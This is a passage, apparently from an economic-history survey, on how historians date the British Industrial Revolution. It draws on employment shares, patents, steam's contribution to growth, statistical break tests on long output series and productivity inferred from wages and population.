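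Historians also disagree about how the share of men working in industry changed after 1700. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that it rose from 34% in 1700 to 50% in 1851. Their 1700 figure is well below the Cambridge estimate of 42%, though the categories may not match exactly. On the Cambridge account, manufacturing's share had long been flat by the early 1800s, and the nineteenth-century growth was in services. Someone tracking only manufacturing's share would therefore have seen almost no change during the years of Watt and Arkwright.

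Even a perfect count of jobs would not show when work was mechanized, because it would count a handloom weaver the same as one who minds a power loom. Shaw-Taylor describes the rural textile and metal trades of the seventeenth century as "factories without machines". The national share of workers in industry also hides regional declines. In Norfolk, perhaps the most industrial county of the seventeenth century, industry's share of working men fell from 63% in 1700 to 39% during the eighteenth century, and many returned to farming.

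The new job figures also raised estimates of industrial productivity growth. If more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer joined later, so more of the growth in output must have come from higher output per worker. On Broadberry and colleagues' figures, industrial output rose 8.3-fold between 1759 and 1851. Industry employed 35% of workers in 1759 and its workforce grew 2.7-fold, so output per worker rose 3.1-fold, or 1.25% a year. If industry had employed only 25% of workers in 1759, its workforce would have grown 3.7-fold and output per worker 2.3-fold, or 0.9% a year.

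In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* (2014), Crafts revised his estimates for this reason. He found that output per industrial worker grew faster than he and others had believed in the 1980s, though more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. The Crafts–Harley view of the whole economy remained almost unchanged, because reclassifying workers between sectors changes how much growth is attributed to each sector but not the total.

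### Patents

The economic historian Richard Sullivan looked for a trend break in the number of English patents and found one in 1757. Patenting grew 0.54% a year before that date (doubling about every 130 years) and 3.63% a year after it (doubling about every 19 years). The break came twelve years before Watt's condenser and Arkwright's water frame were patented, so patenting had already begun to grow faster by then.

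A count of patents, though, gives Watt's condenser the same weight as a device that nobody bought. Inventors also had to pay for patents, and many never got one. Samuel Crompton never patented the spinning mule, one of the most important machines of the age. If inventors became keener to protect their ideas as markets grew, patents could rise faster than invention did. Berg and Hudson would add that much innovation was of kinds that inventors seldom patented, such as new hand skills and new ways to organize credit or sell cloth.

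They still accepted patents as a rough guide, and noted that productivity growth picked up about forty years after patenting did. That would be around 1800, which fits the older productivity estimates. Crafts's 2019 figures put the pickup between 1830 and 1856. Since the date for invention hasn't changed, the lag becomes seventy to a hundred years.

### Steam

Steam is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, which has much room for improvement and eventually finds many uses in many industries. Economists expect such technologies to raise productivity only after a delay. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, measured that delay for steam.

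He split steam's contribution to growth in output per worker into two parts. The first is the effect of giving each worker more steam-powered equipment. It equals the growth of that equipment per worker multiplied by the equipment's share of national income. The second is the effect of improvements in the engines and railways, and equals their TFP growth multiplied by their share of output. Both are measured in percentage points a year.

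| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steam engines per worker | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Better steam engines | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| More railway equipment per worker | – | – | 0.15 |
| Better railways | – | – | 0.05 |
| Total | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.24 |

Steam's contribution was too small to notice before 1830. Most of its later contribution came from railways, which Watt's engine alone could not have powered. Crafts later extended the calculation beyond 1860 and found that steam contributed most after about 1850, more than eighty years after Watt's patent. In that period, extra equipment and technical improvement each added roughly 0.2 percentage points.

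The main reason is that steam stayed expensive. The capital cost of an engine did not fall between 1800 and about 1840, and water power remained cheaper for most textile mills until the 1830s. Engineers then raised the working pressure of engines, and by the mid-1850s the cost of steam power had fallen by about half. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. Farming, and services other than transport, hardly used steam.

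Redesigning other machinery around steam also took time. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the famous textile machines for other kinds of power. He thought that any important further advances due to steam came only between 1847 and 1860.

How much steam mattered depends partly on what would have happened without it. Von Tunzelmann calculated that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower, because people would have used older engines, water and horses. The historian Gary Hawke similarly calculated that railways saved £9.7 million in 1850, or just under 2% of GDP. These "social savings" estimates assume that investors would have put the same money into something else that paid just as well. Crafts counted the railway equipment itself as part of steam's contribution, which in effect assumes that nobody would have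 made the investment otherwise. He thought many economists would prefer an estimate between the two. He also left out any benefit from steam changing how other industries worked, so his figures could be somewhat low.

Steam was only part of the new technology, and Crafts made the same calculation for all the modernized industries together (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways). They contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78% annual growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860. That growth rate was just under 0.5 points higher than in 1700–1780, so a few industries could account for nearly all the acceleration. This makes the Crafts–Harley view easier to reconcile with the fame of the inventions.

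Later technologies raised productivity sooner than steam did. Electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to American growth in output per worker between 1899 and 1929, and computers and communications equipment added 0.61 between 1974 and 1990. Public excitement about electricity began in the 1880s, but the main gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers redesigned factories around electric wiring instead of the long rotating shafts that had carried power to each machine. Crafts concluded that the delay had shortened from one technology to the next, so steam's eighty-year delay can't be applied to other technologies.

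### Why the dates differ

| Yardstick | Date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men in farming | Steep fall between 1600 and 1740 | Workers moving into manufacturing, mostly by hand |
| Patents | 1757 | A faster rise in the inventions people paid to protect |
| Steam's contribution to productivity | Visible after 1830, largest after about 1850 | Steam becoming cheap and common enough to affect the whole economy |

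The first and last dates are about two centuries apart, and better data would probably not bring them together, because workers can move from farming to industry without much increase in output per industrial worker. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England's industrial workforce grew 0.48% a year between 1381 and 1700, while output per industrial worker grew only 0.03% a year. Between 1700 and 1851, as industry added machines as well as workers, the rates for Britain as a whole were 0.76% and 0.90%.

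New machines can hold productivity down at first. Workers have to learn unfamiliar tasks, and early models break down or soon become obsolete. Money spent replacing those models counts as investment, although it may add little to output.

The longest delay arises because Crafts's method multiplies the growth of steam-engine capital per worker by that capital's share of national income. The growth rate was nearly the same in 1760–1800 (4.3% a year) as in 1830–60 (4.9%), but the income share rose from 0.1% to 0.7%, which raised steam's contribution from 0.004 to 0.03 points. Steam had been spreading quickly all along but, like the modern sector in Mokyr's example, it started from a base too small to affect the total.

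## Finding breaks in the output series

Researchers can use counts of jobs, patents and steam engines to date changes in parts of an economy, but to date a change in the growth of total output, they need a long annual series and a rule for telling a lasting change from a run of good or bad years. Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors built such a series for Britain. Researchers who applied different rules to it have dated the modern break to 1781, 1822 and 1853.

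### Six centuries of annual estimates

Broadberry's team published its full estimates in 2015. They cover every year from 1270 to 1870, for England alone before 1700 and for Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland) afterwards. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) explains how the team estimated the output of farming, industry and services separately and then combined them.

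For farming, the team multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield per acre, and the number of each kind of animal by the milk, meat or wool produced per animal. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors up to 1492, from probate inventories between 1553 and 1720, and from farmers' own account books after that. For the years between 1492 and 1553, the team measured how food consumption responded to prices and wages before and after the gap, then applied that pattern to the known prices and wages within it.

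The medieval figures also depend on assumptions about peasants, who left few accounts. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, assumes that crop yields on the lords' own land were typical of all English farming and describes its livestock estimates as provisional.

For industry before 1700, the team used records of wool and cloth exports, a reconstruction of which blast furnaces were working each year, and the duties that tin producers paid. It estimated book production from titles in the British Library. From 1700 it used Crafts and Harley's industrial index, with some new series added. A break in industrial output after 1700 is therefore largely a break in that index and can't independently confirm it.

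Services include trade, shipping, finance and government, each with its own indicator. The team had none for housing and domestic service, so it assumed that both grew in line with population, which means they add nothing to growth per head. To combine the sectors, the team started from their shares of value added in 1841 and worked backwards, updating the shares roughly every fifty years, which avoids measuring the whole period at one year's prices.

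### A smoothed trend

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), Crafts and Mills extended this series to 1913 with Charles Feinstein's estimates for the United Kingdom and looked for changes in its trend. They assumed the figures were reliable. Clark, and later Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, used wage data instead and reached different dates.

Crafts and Mills began with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through data. They applied it to the logarithm of output, because steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The filter's trend is the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

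sum of (output − trend)² + λ × sum of (yearly change in the trend's slope)²

The first part measures how far the trend is from the data, and the second measures how much the trend bends. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ were zero, the trend would copy output, and if it were very large, the trend would be a straight line. Economists commonly set λ at 100 for annual data, but Crafts and Mills chose 10,000, which gives a much smoother curve.

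On this measure, trend growth of GDP per head stayed close to zero until the late seventeenth century, then became slightly positive and peaked at about 1.25% a year in the mid-nineteenth century. These rates are small relative to their uncertainty. Actual growth varied so much from year to year that the standard error, which measures how far off an estimate is likely to be, was about 0.8 percentage points.

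Crafts and Mills therefore applied a lenient test, asking when trend growth exceeded zero by at least one standard error. If true growth were zero, an estimate would still pass about one time in six. GDP per head passed in 1347–52, in 1662–88, and then continuously only from 1830. Researchers usually require about two standard errors, which GDP per head never reached, even in the railway age. (Crafts and Mills once give the peak as 1.93%, which would have passed, but the lower figure fits their chart and summary.) Total GDP did pass this stricter test at its peak in 1851, when growth was 2.41%, with a range of 0.81% to 4.01%.

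The brief pass in 1347–52 shows a weakness of smoothing. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed almost half the population within a few years. Output per head jumped because each survivor had more land and equipment. The filter turned this sudden jump in level into several years of apparent growth. It would also blur a sudden change in the growth rate, because each point on the curve depends on data from earlier and later years.

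The standard errors rise steeply at the ends of the series, where there are data on only one side. Crafts and Mills cut their charts off at 1300 and 1900 for this reason. Anyone watching for a takeoff as it happens is always working with the end of the series, where the smoothed trend is least reliable.

### A trend made of straight lines

Taken literally, the two-standard-error result means that a Victorian forecaster could not have ruled out a return to zero growth. Crafts and Mills thought this the wrong conclusion and turned to a segmented trend, a line that stays straight except at a few dates, where its slope changes. Leaving out the terms for the Black Death, their equation is:

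log of GDP per head = a + b × year + c₁ × (years since 1663) + c₂ × (years since 1707) + c₃ × (years since 1822) + deviation

Each "years since" term is zero until its date and then rises by one a year, so growth is b before 1663, b + c₁ between 1663 and 1707, and so on. The estimates, in percent per year, are b = 0.026, c₁ = 0.816, c₂ = −0.570 and c₃ = 0.757. Adding each estimate to the ones before it gives the growth rates below. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data if the model is right.

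| Period | Growth of GDP per head, per year | 95% interval | Rise over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1352–1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | 8% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | 45% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | 37% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | 155% |

Crafts and Mills treated the Black Death as a one-off 36% rise in the level of GDP per head, with the same 0.03% growth before and after. This removes the false burst of growth that the filter produced.

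The intervals are far narrower than the filter's, even though the data are the same, because the model assumes that trend growth was exactly constant between breaks. All 115 years from 1707 to 1822 therefore help to estimate a single growth rate. If growth drifted within that period, the narrow interval is misleading.

Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye. They started from the written account by Broadberry's team, in which growth per head began some time between the Civil War and 1688, slowed in the early eighteenth century and passed 1% a year by the 1830s. They then tried nearby dates and found that their original dates gave the best overall fit. Algorithms existed that could search for several breaks at once, but Crafts and Mills did not yet trust them for series in which one year's deviation carries over into the next. They called their models descriptive devices.

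Crafts and Mills concluded that their findings agreed with the account by Broadberry's team, but some agreement was likely because they had taken the approximate dates from it. Their confidence intervals cover only the growth rates and don't allow for error in the dates, and they gave no range for 1822 itself. We can be much more confident that growth rose at some point in the early nineteenth century, because the change in slope at 1822 is about fifteen times its standard error. It would remain significant after any plausible correction for picking the date after seeing the data.

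GDP per head alone would have made the burst of growth after 1663 look like a lasting takeoff. At 0.84% a year, it was not much slower than growth after 1822, and the uncertainty intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. It lasted 44 years, and then growth fell by two-thirds. Population helps distinguish the two periods. Broadberry notes that population stagnated and then fell slightly in the late seventeenth century, which left more land and capital for each person. In the nineteenth century, population grew rapidly and output per head rose anyway. The economist Simon Kuznets made rising population and output per head together part of his definition of modern economic growth, because a shrinking population can't raise output per head indefinitely.

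Scholars also disagree about whether the slow growth after 1707 counts as growth. Jack Goldstone argued in *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) that the new data show no sustained strong growth in British or Dutch income per head before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. He saw short bursts followed by long stagnation. Crafts and Mills's interval for the growth rate in 1707–1822 excludes zero, but at 0.27% a year income takes more than 250 years to double. Much of the disagreement is over what to call a positive growth rate that is too slow to notice within a lifetime.

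### How population moves the date

Crafts and Mills fitted similar models to GDP and industrial output, both in total and per person. The table compares the last break in each segmented trend with the date from which the smoothed trend stayed at least one standard error above zero.

| Series | Smoothed trend above zero from | Last break in segmented trend | Growth before the break | Growth after the break |
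|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 1751 | 1781 | 0.60% (0.56–0.64) | 2.04% (2.00–2.08) |
| Industrial output | 1758 | 1781 | 0.67% (0.65–0.69) | 2.66% (2.61–2.71) |
| Industrial output per head | 1807 | 1822 | 0.63% (0.51–0.75) | 1.62% (1.44–1.80) |
| GDP per head | 1830 | 1822 | 0.27% (0.21–0.33) | 1.03% (0.97–1.09) |

The same data give two onsets 41 years apart, depending on whether output is divided by population. Britain's annual output grew greatly in the decades after 1781, mainly because its population did. Total output gives a date close to Ashton's 1782 and Hoffmann's 1780, while output per head supports the later dates that followed from Crafts and Harley's revisions. Both dates are valid, but the earlier one matters more when planning for coal or warship demand.

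The two sets of straight lines are slightly inconsistent, though. If total GDP grew 2.04% a year between 1782 and 1822 while GDP per head grew 0.27%, population must have grown nearly 1.8% a year. That is faster than the roughly 1.5% that Crafts's 1985 figures imply for 1801–31, when population growth was near its peak. The inconsistency probably arises because a single line from 1781 to 1913 overstates the growth of total output in its early decades.

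Crafts and Mills reached a similar view with a different method. For total GDP and industrial output, they got a better fit after 1781 with a cubic curve, which lets the growth rate rise and then fall. On that curve, GDP growth peaked at 2.27% a year in 1857 and industrial growth at 2.99% in 1842. For the per-head series, the cubic curve fit no better than a straight line.

The onset is harder to define when the trend is a curve. Under straight-line trends, one steady growth rate replaced another in 1781, whereas under the cubic the growth rate only began to change that year and was not steady for the next sixty or seventy years. An observer who expected a new growth regime to begin with a jump would have seen little sign of it in the 1780s.

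### Other ways to choose the dates

Researchers who choose break dates by eye might choose different ones, so a natural remedy is to let an algorithm choose. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, did this for a large set of British series. For each possible year, he calculated how much better a trend with a break in that year fitted the data than a trend without one. He then took the year with the largest improvement and tested whether that improvement was too large to be due to chance. The threshold has to be high, partly because the best of some fifty candidate years will show a sizeable improvement by chance.

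Pereira found two breaks in the Crafts–Harley industrial index. Trend growth rose from 0.7% to 1.7% a year in 1773, and from 2.0% to 3.4% in 1822. In Hoffmann's index, he found breaks at 1780 and 1813. He also reports that earlier work by Crafts and Mills put the breaks in industrial output at 1776 and 1831. Estimates of industry's first acceleration based on the Crafts–Harley index or similar data fall between 1773 and 1781, which is close agreement for this subject.

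The evidence for the second break is weaker. Pereira's test can find only one break at a time, so he split the data into 1750–1800 and 1800–50, which allows at most one break in each period, whenever the real changes happened. For the break at 1822, he prints a test statistic of 3.1, when even weak significance required more than 20. The figure may be a misprint, but as printed it does not support a break.

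Pereira was mainly interested in single industries. He found breaks between 1750 and 1800 in all but four of his series, and growth usually rose afterwards. Linen went from 1.2% to 2.4% a year, woollen cloth from 0.6% to 1.6%, and paper from 1.4% to 1.7%. He concluded that growth had spread well beyond cotton and iron, which would support Temin against the Crafts–Harley view. The wool and linen figures help that case, but several of the breaks are doubtful. The sugar break comes in 1797, so the 8.4% growth rate after it rests on three years of data. The export break comes in 1781, at the bottom of the wartime slump, so some of the 5.3% growth that followed was recovery. Pereira made the same point about the years after the Napoleonic Wars, when he could not separate faster growth from a return to the earlier trend. In the later window, only 16 of 29 industries sped up after their breaks.

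Greasley, Madsen and Wohar (2013), in *Long-run growth empirics and new challenges for unified theory*, also used statistical tests to find breaks, mainly to compare long-run productivity across thirteen countries. For Britain, they extended the Broadberry estimates to 2011 and applied a model with exactly two breaks. Crafts and Mills report that this produced upward shifts in 1582 and 1853. The first is about eighty years before Crafts and Mills's own 1663 break, in the middle of what looks like three centuries of near-stagnation in their model. The second is three decades after their 1822 break.

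Crafts and Mills called this analysis superficial and noted that it gave no growth rates for the three periods. The number of breaks probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Crafts and Mills needed five breaks by 1913, counting the start and end of the Black Death. A model with only two breaks has to cover more than seven centuries, including the fast growth of the twentieth century, so the best-fitting dates may be compromises that match no single event. An algorithm avoids picking dates by eye, but the researcher still has to choose how many breaks to allow and which years to include.

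### Permanent and temporary shocks

Every rule so far has needed an assumption about what happens after an unusual year. Suppose a bad harvest cuts output by 5%. One possibility is that output returns to its old path within a few years, so the harvest makes no difference in the long run. Economists call such a series trend-stationary. The other possibility is that growth resumes from the lower level and output stays 5% below its old path for good. They call that series difference-stationary, or say that it has a unit root. With output again in logarithms, the two versions are:

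- Temporary shocks: output = a + b × year + a deviation that fades
- Permanent shocks: output = last year's output + b + this year's shock

Whether surprises in output are permanent or fade affects how easily anyone can identify a new growth regime. In Crafts and Mills's model of GDP per head, the typical yearly surprise is about 5.5%. If surprises were permanent, their combined effect after 25 years would typically be 5.5 × √25, or about 27%. The faster growth after 1822 added only about 20% to output per head in its first 25 years, so chance could have produced a change as large. If surprises fade as the model implies, output per head is typically within about 7% of its trend, and a gap of 20% is hard to attribute to chance. The 5.5% is an average over six centuries, and the typical surprise was probably smaller by 1822. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles,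 1270-1870*, found that recessions tended to become milder after about 1670 as the economy grew and diversified.

The dispute over Britain began with a 1989 paper in which Crafts, Leybourne and Mills argued that the trend in industrial output between 1700 and 1913 moved at random, so a single straight line could not describe it. In 1994, David Greasley and Les Oxley proposed that shocks to industrial output were permanent between 1780 and 1851 but temporary before and after. They thought this made the Industrial Revolution a distinct period in the history of the whole economy. The idea has some appeal, since a useful invention should raise output permanently, while a bad harvest should lower it only temporarily.

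Crafts and Mills objected to Greasley and Oxley's criterion, arguing that an industrial revolution is a large rise in trend growth, whether or not shocks are permanent. They also argued that the test compared permanent shocks only with a straight trend, and that the hypothesis of permanent shocks could be rejected once the trend was allowed to curve.

Neither side changed its position. Greasley and Oxley (1996), in *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992*, used a different measure and found that the effects of shocks lasted longer during the Industrial Revolution than in the twentieth century. Crafts and Mills (1997), in *Endogenous Innovation, Trend Growth, and the British Industrial Revolution*, called Greasley and Oxley's challenge "interesting but ultimately unconvincing". Greasley and Oxley (1997), in *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution*,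 kept their dates but agreed that any such model is at best an approximation.

Crafts and Mills seem right that a change in how long shocks last does not by itself date the onset of faster growth, since an economy could have permanent shocks and no growth at all. The statistical question is harder to settle because the result depends on where the researcher puts the breaks.

A researcher who ignores a break can easily mistake temporary shocks for permanent ones. On Crafts and Mills's figures, GDP per head grew slowly from 1707 to 1822 and faster from then until 1913. A straight line drawn on a logarithmic scale from 1707 to 1913 would put GDP per head in 1822 nearly 50% above its actual trend. GDP per head would therefore stay below the line for generations, and a standard test would count this as a permanent shock, although only the slope of the trend had changed.

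Crafts and Mills found this effect in the real data. They used the Dickey–Fuller test, in which a more negative statistic is stronger evidence that shocks fade. The p-value is the chance of a statistic at least that negative if shocks were permanent.

| GDP per head | Test statistic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1664–1913 as one straight line | −1.11 | 0.92 |
| 1664–1707 | −5.64 | under 0.01 |
| 1708–1822 | −5.99 | under 0.01 |
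| 1823–1913 | −3.99 | 0.01 |

If the model allows no breaks after 1663, the data give no reason to doubt that shocks were permanent. Adding breaks at 1707 and 1822 yields strong evidence in every period that shocks faded. The probabilities somewhat overstate this evidence because they treat the break dates as fixed in advance, although Crafts and Mills chose them after looking at the series.

For industrial output, the 2017 tests partly support Greasley and Oxley. With a straight trend from 1782 to 1851, the test statistic was −2.75 (p = 0.22), so permanent shocks remained possible in the years that Greasley and Oxley had singled out. With a straight trend from 1782 to 1913, the statistic was −3.35, a borderline result. A cubic curve over the same period gave −5.90, which is strong evidence that shocks faded, and Crafts and Mills preferred the curve because it fitted better. They also could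 not rule out permanent shocks in industrial output before 1446, when nobody thinks England was having an industrial revolution. If permanent shocks occurred in both periods, they are weak evidence that growth has entered a new regime.

The same sensitivity appears in other countries. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two breaks in each country's output and rejected the hypothesis that shocks are permanent for three-quarters of the countries, about 50% more than with one break. Some of those extra rejections probably correct the mistake of fitting a single straight trend to a series whose trend had changed. But the more breaks a researcher allows, the more closely the trend can follow the data, and with a break every few years almost any series would appear to return to its trend. A researcher therefore needs some other reason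 to stop adding breaks. For Britain, Crafts and Mills relied on the historical record, linking the late seventeenth-century break to the growth of overseas trade and of London, and the 1822 break to the delayed effect of new technology.

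## Inferring productivity from wages and population

Records of early output are patchy, but wages and population are better documented. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used wages and population to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They date the onset of productivity growth to 1600 and find only a modest acceleration during the Industrial Revolution. The 1600 date held up through several drafts, but the estimate of the later acceleration changed greatly.

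### More people on the same land

England's land was limited. As population grew, people had to farm each field more intensively and plough poorer soil, so each extra worker added less to output. Employers would pay only what an extra worker added, so wages fell. If wages did not fall while population rose, productivity must have risen too.

In the simplest version, output is A × Z^α × L^(1−α), where A is productivity, Z is land and L is labour. Setting the wage equal to what one more worker adds, and taking logarithms, gives:

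w = constant + a − αl

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real daily wage, productivity and labour. Labour is assumed to be proportional to population. The number α measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows.

An ordinary regression of wages on population would give the wrong α. Higher productivity raised wages, and higher wages helped population to grow, so the two could rise together even though extra workers pushed wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore used the Black Death, a change in population that the economy did not cause. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They estimated α at 0.70.

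Suppose population doubles. If productivity stays the same, wages fall to 2^(−0.7), or 62%, of their old level. If wages stay flat instead, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 62%.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and real wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After 1630, the country began to support more people at higher wages.

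The method assumes that workers earned what they added to output. Underpayment by a constant percentage would not affect the result, but if underpayment shrank as workers became freer to change jobs, the equation would count the change as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues used Clark's wages for unskilled building workers partly because such work was relatively voluntary. Their "productivity" covers much more than technology, including the effects of foreign trade and of changes in who controlled the land.

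### A break around 1600

Bouscasse and colleagues dated the onset with a model that separates lasting changes in productivity from temporary ones and lets the average growth rate change twice. They assumed one change came in 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution. The other could come in any decade between 1550 and 1800, and they estimated the probability that it came in each one.

The most likely decade for the break was the 1600s, and the next two were also fairly likely. The probability that the break came before 1640 was 60%, and that it came before 1680, 73%. Bouscasse and colleagues use these figures to argue that growth began before the Civil War of 1642–51 and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many economists credit with making property secure. The evidence leans that way, but a 27% chance that the break came in 1680 or later is too large to say flatly that growth "began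 in 1600".

These probabilities also depend on the assumption that there was an early break. Bouscasse and colleagues' 2023 draft allowed for no change before 1770 and gave that a probability of about one in five. When they allowed only one break in the whole period, the data favoured the earlier date, but not overwhelmingly. The probabilities had two peaks, with 54% falling between 1570 and 1670 and 39% between 1760 and 1860.

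Other evidence supports an early break. Farming's share of employment began a long decline at about the same time. In Crafts and Mills's model, GDP per head started to rise only around 1663. But population was still growing in the early seventeenth century, so the first productivity gains may have fed more people instead of raising GDP per head.

### How much did growth speed up later?

The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model, though all four versions place the second change at 1810. The rates below are percentages per decade.

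| Version of the model | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital and the response of population to income | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
| Also lets days worked per person vary | 3% | 6% |

In the first version, productivity grows by nearly 2% a year after 1810, faster than Feinstein's old estimate of 1.3%. In the third version, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, it grows by about 0.5% a year, close to Antràs and Voth's figures for 1801–60. The plausible ranges for growth in this version, 1–4% a decade before 1810 and 3–8% a decade after, overlap slightly.

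Most of the difference comes from land. After 1760 England's population grew extremely fast. If land mattered as much as before, this growth should have pushed wages down hard, and only a surge in productivity could explain why they rose instead. For example, if population doubles and wages rise 20%, productivity must have risen 95% with α at 0.70, but only 53% with α at 0.35.

Bouscasse and colleagues had good reason to think that land became less important. People once got most of their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, which take a lot of land to produce, while coal takes very little. Wrigley's figures, which they reprint, imply that coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 50% in 1700 and 92% in 1850.

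To estimate how fast land's importance fell, they added data on rents and capital from 1760 onward. Rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast, which suggests that extra land had become less valuable to production. Before the Industrial Revolution, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54%, but in 1860 it raised output by only 0.29%. Because the formula for output was changing, they measured productivity growth by how much more each decade's methods would produce from the same inputs than the previous decade's.

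One weakness of this correction is that the model holds land's importance constant until 1760, the first year with figures for capital, although coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700. Some of the estimated productivity growth after 1600 may therefore come from the shift to coal, which the model separates out only after 1760.

The other weakness is that the formula, taken literally, implies that workers earned only 23% of national income in 1760 and 36% in 1860. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts labour's share at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues explain that their figures overstate land's share of income if land and labour are poor substitutes. They kept the simpler formula because the more general one was hard to combine with changes in land's importance. The exact division of growth between productivity and land is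 therefore uncertain.

The same choices explain why the paper's headline changed so much between drafts.

| | 2021 draft | 2023 draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per decade after 1600 | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Growth per decade after the second change | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| Date of the second change | 1810 | About 1770 | 1810 |
| How they chose that date | Estimated | Assumed | Assumed |
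| Rise in productivity, 1500–1850 | About 440% | About 130% | 96% |

In their 2021 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues held land's importance constant and used the data to estimate when productivity growth began and when it accelerated. They dated the acceleration to 1810, and 1800 was the only other date they could not clearly reject. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution had been revolutionary, as Deane and Cole's figures implied. The abstract of the published paper instead attributes much of the faster output growth to the declining importance of land. Although the wage and population records had hardly changed, the estimated acceleration fell from 14 percentage points a decade in the first draft to 3 in the published version, while the estimated onset stayed at 1600.

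Although the preferred model doesn't count land's declining importance as productivity growth, the decline helps explain why higher incomes lasted. When land is limited, steady productivity growth raises wages only up to a limit, because higher wages speed up population growth until it cancels further gains. In the model, the logarithm of the long-run wage is a constant plus μ/(αγ), where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is land's importance in production, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land mattered as much as it did before industrialization, and 19-fold if it mattered as little as it did in 1860.

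Population also responded slowly to income. Doubling income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so wages could stay high for centuries before falling back. Even a long rise in wages therefore did not prove that an economy had escaped the limits of its land.

### Days worked and annual pay

The equation uses daily wages, but people did not always work the same number of days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated how many days people worked by comparing the pay of workers hired by the year with daily rates. By their estimates, days worked per person dropped sharply after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then rose far above the old level.

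If people worked more days, the supply of labour grew faster than the population, and productivity must have risen more to keep wages from falling. Adding estimates of days worked to the preferred model raises productivity growth from 2% to 3% per decade before 1810, and from 5% to 6% per decade after. Bouscasse and colleagues also tried Humphries and Weisdorf's annual incomes in place of daily wages and got a similar productivity series, except in the earliest part. Other historians dispute the rise in days worked, but the onset is 1600 with or without it.

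### Why Clark's series looks so different

Clark's productivity series for England begins in 1209 and shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Robert Allen's estimates for farming show productivity 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark wrote that the swings in his series, unless they were measurement errors, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy.

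Clark calculated productivity growth as a weighted average of the growth in wages, land rents and returns on capital, much as Antràs and Voth did for later years. This requires accurate rents. After the Black Death, labour was scarce and land plentiful, so wages should have risen and rents fallen, and the two should largely have cancelled out in the average. If the recorded rents don't show the fall, the high wages of the fifteenth century look like high productivity. In their 2021 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues suspected that this had happened, because Clark's rents were almost flat between 1250 and 1600 even though land per worker changed enormously.

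Clark later revised the rents. Between 1250 and 1500 they fell 32% in his 2010 series and rose 45% in his 2016 series. Rents this uncertain are weak evidence about medieval productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues used no rent data before 1760, which avoids the problem but makes their early results depend more on the assumed link between wages and population.

An error in Clark's 2010 series, which he corrected in 2016, also created a false drop in productivity of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark weighted each year's changes by the previous year's income shares, while Bouscasse and colleagues used the average of the two periods being compared. This difference explains an important part of the gap between their estimates before 1600. To estimate labour's share, Clark assumed that 34% of the population worked 300 days a year throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Humphries and Weisdorf's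 findings.

When Bouscasse and colleagues put their own wages, rents, returns and weights into Clark's formula, using the averaged weights, they nearly reproduced their own series. So their remaining disagreement with Clark is mostly about data. But because they took their main wage series from Clark, their work is not a fully independent check on his.

### Why wages stagnated

In Clark's figures, the real wages of building labourers fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. In Feinstein's and Allen's series, wages stagnate for a few more decades. Allen named this stagnation "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who in the 1840s accused industrialists of growing rich at their workers' expense.

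Engels argued that output grew but employers kept the gains. Allen's figures supported this, as labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey used Allen's work to warn about AI, reporting that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%.

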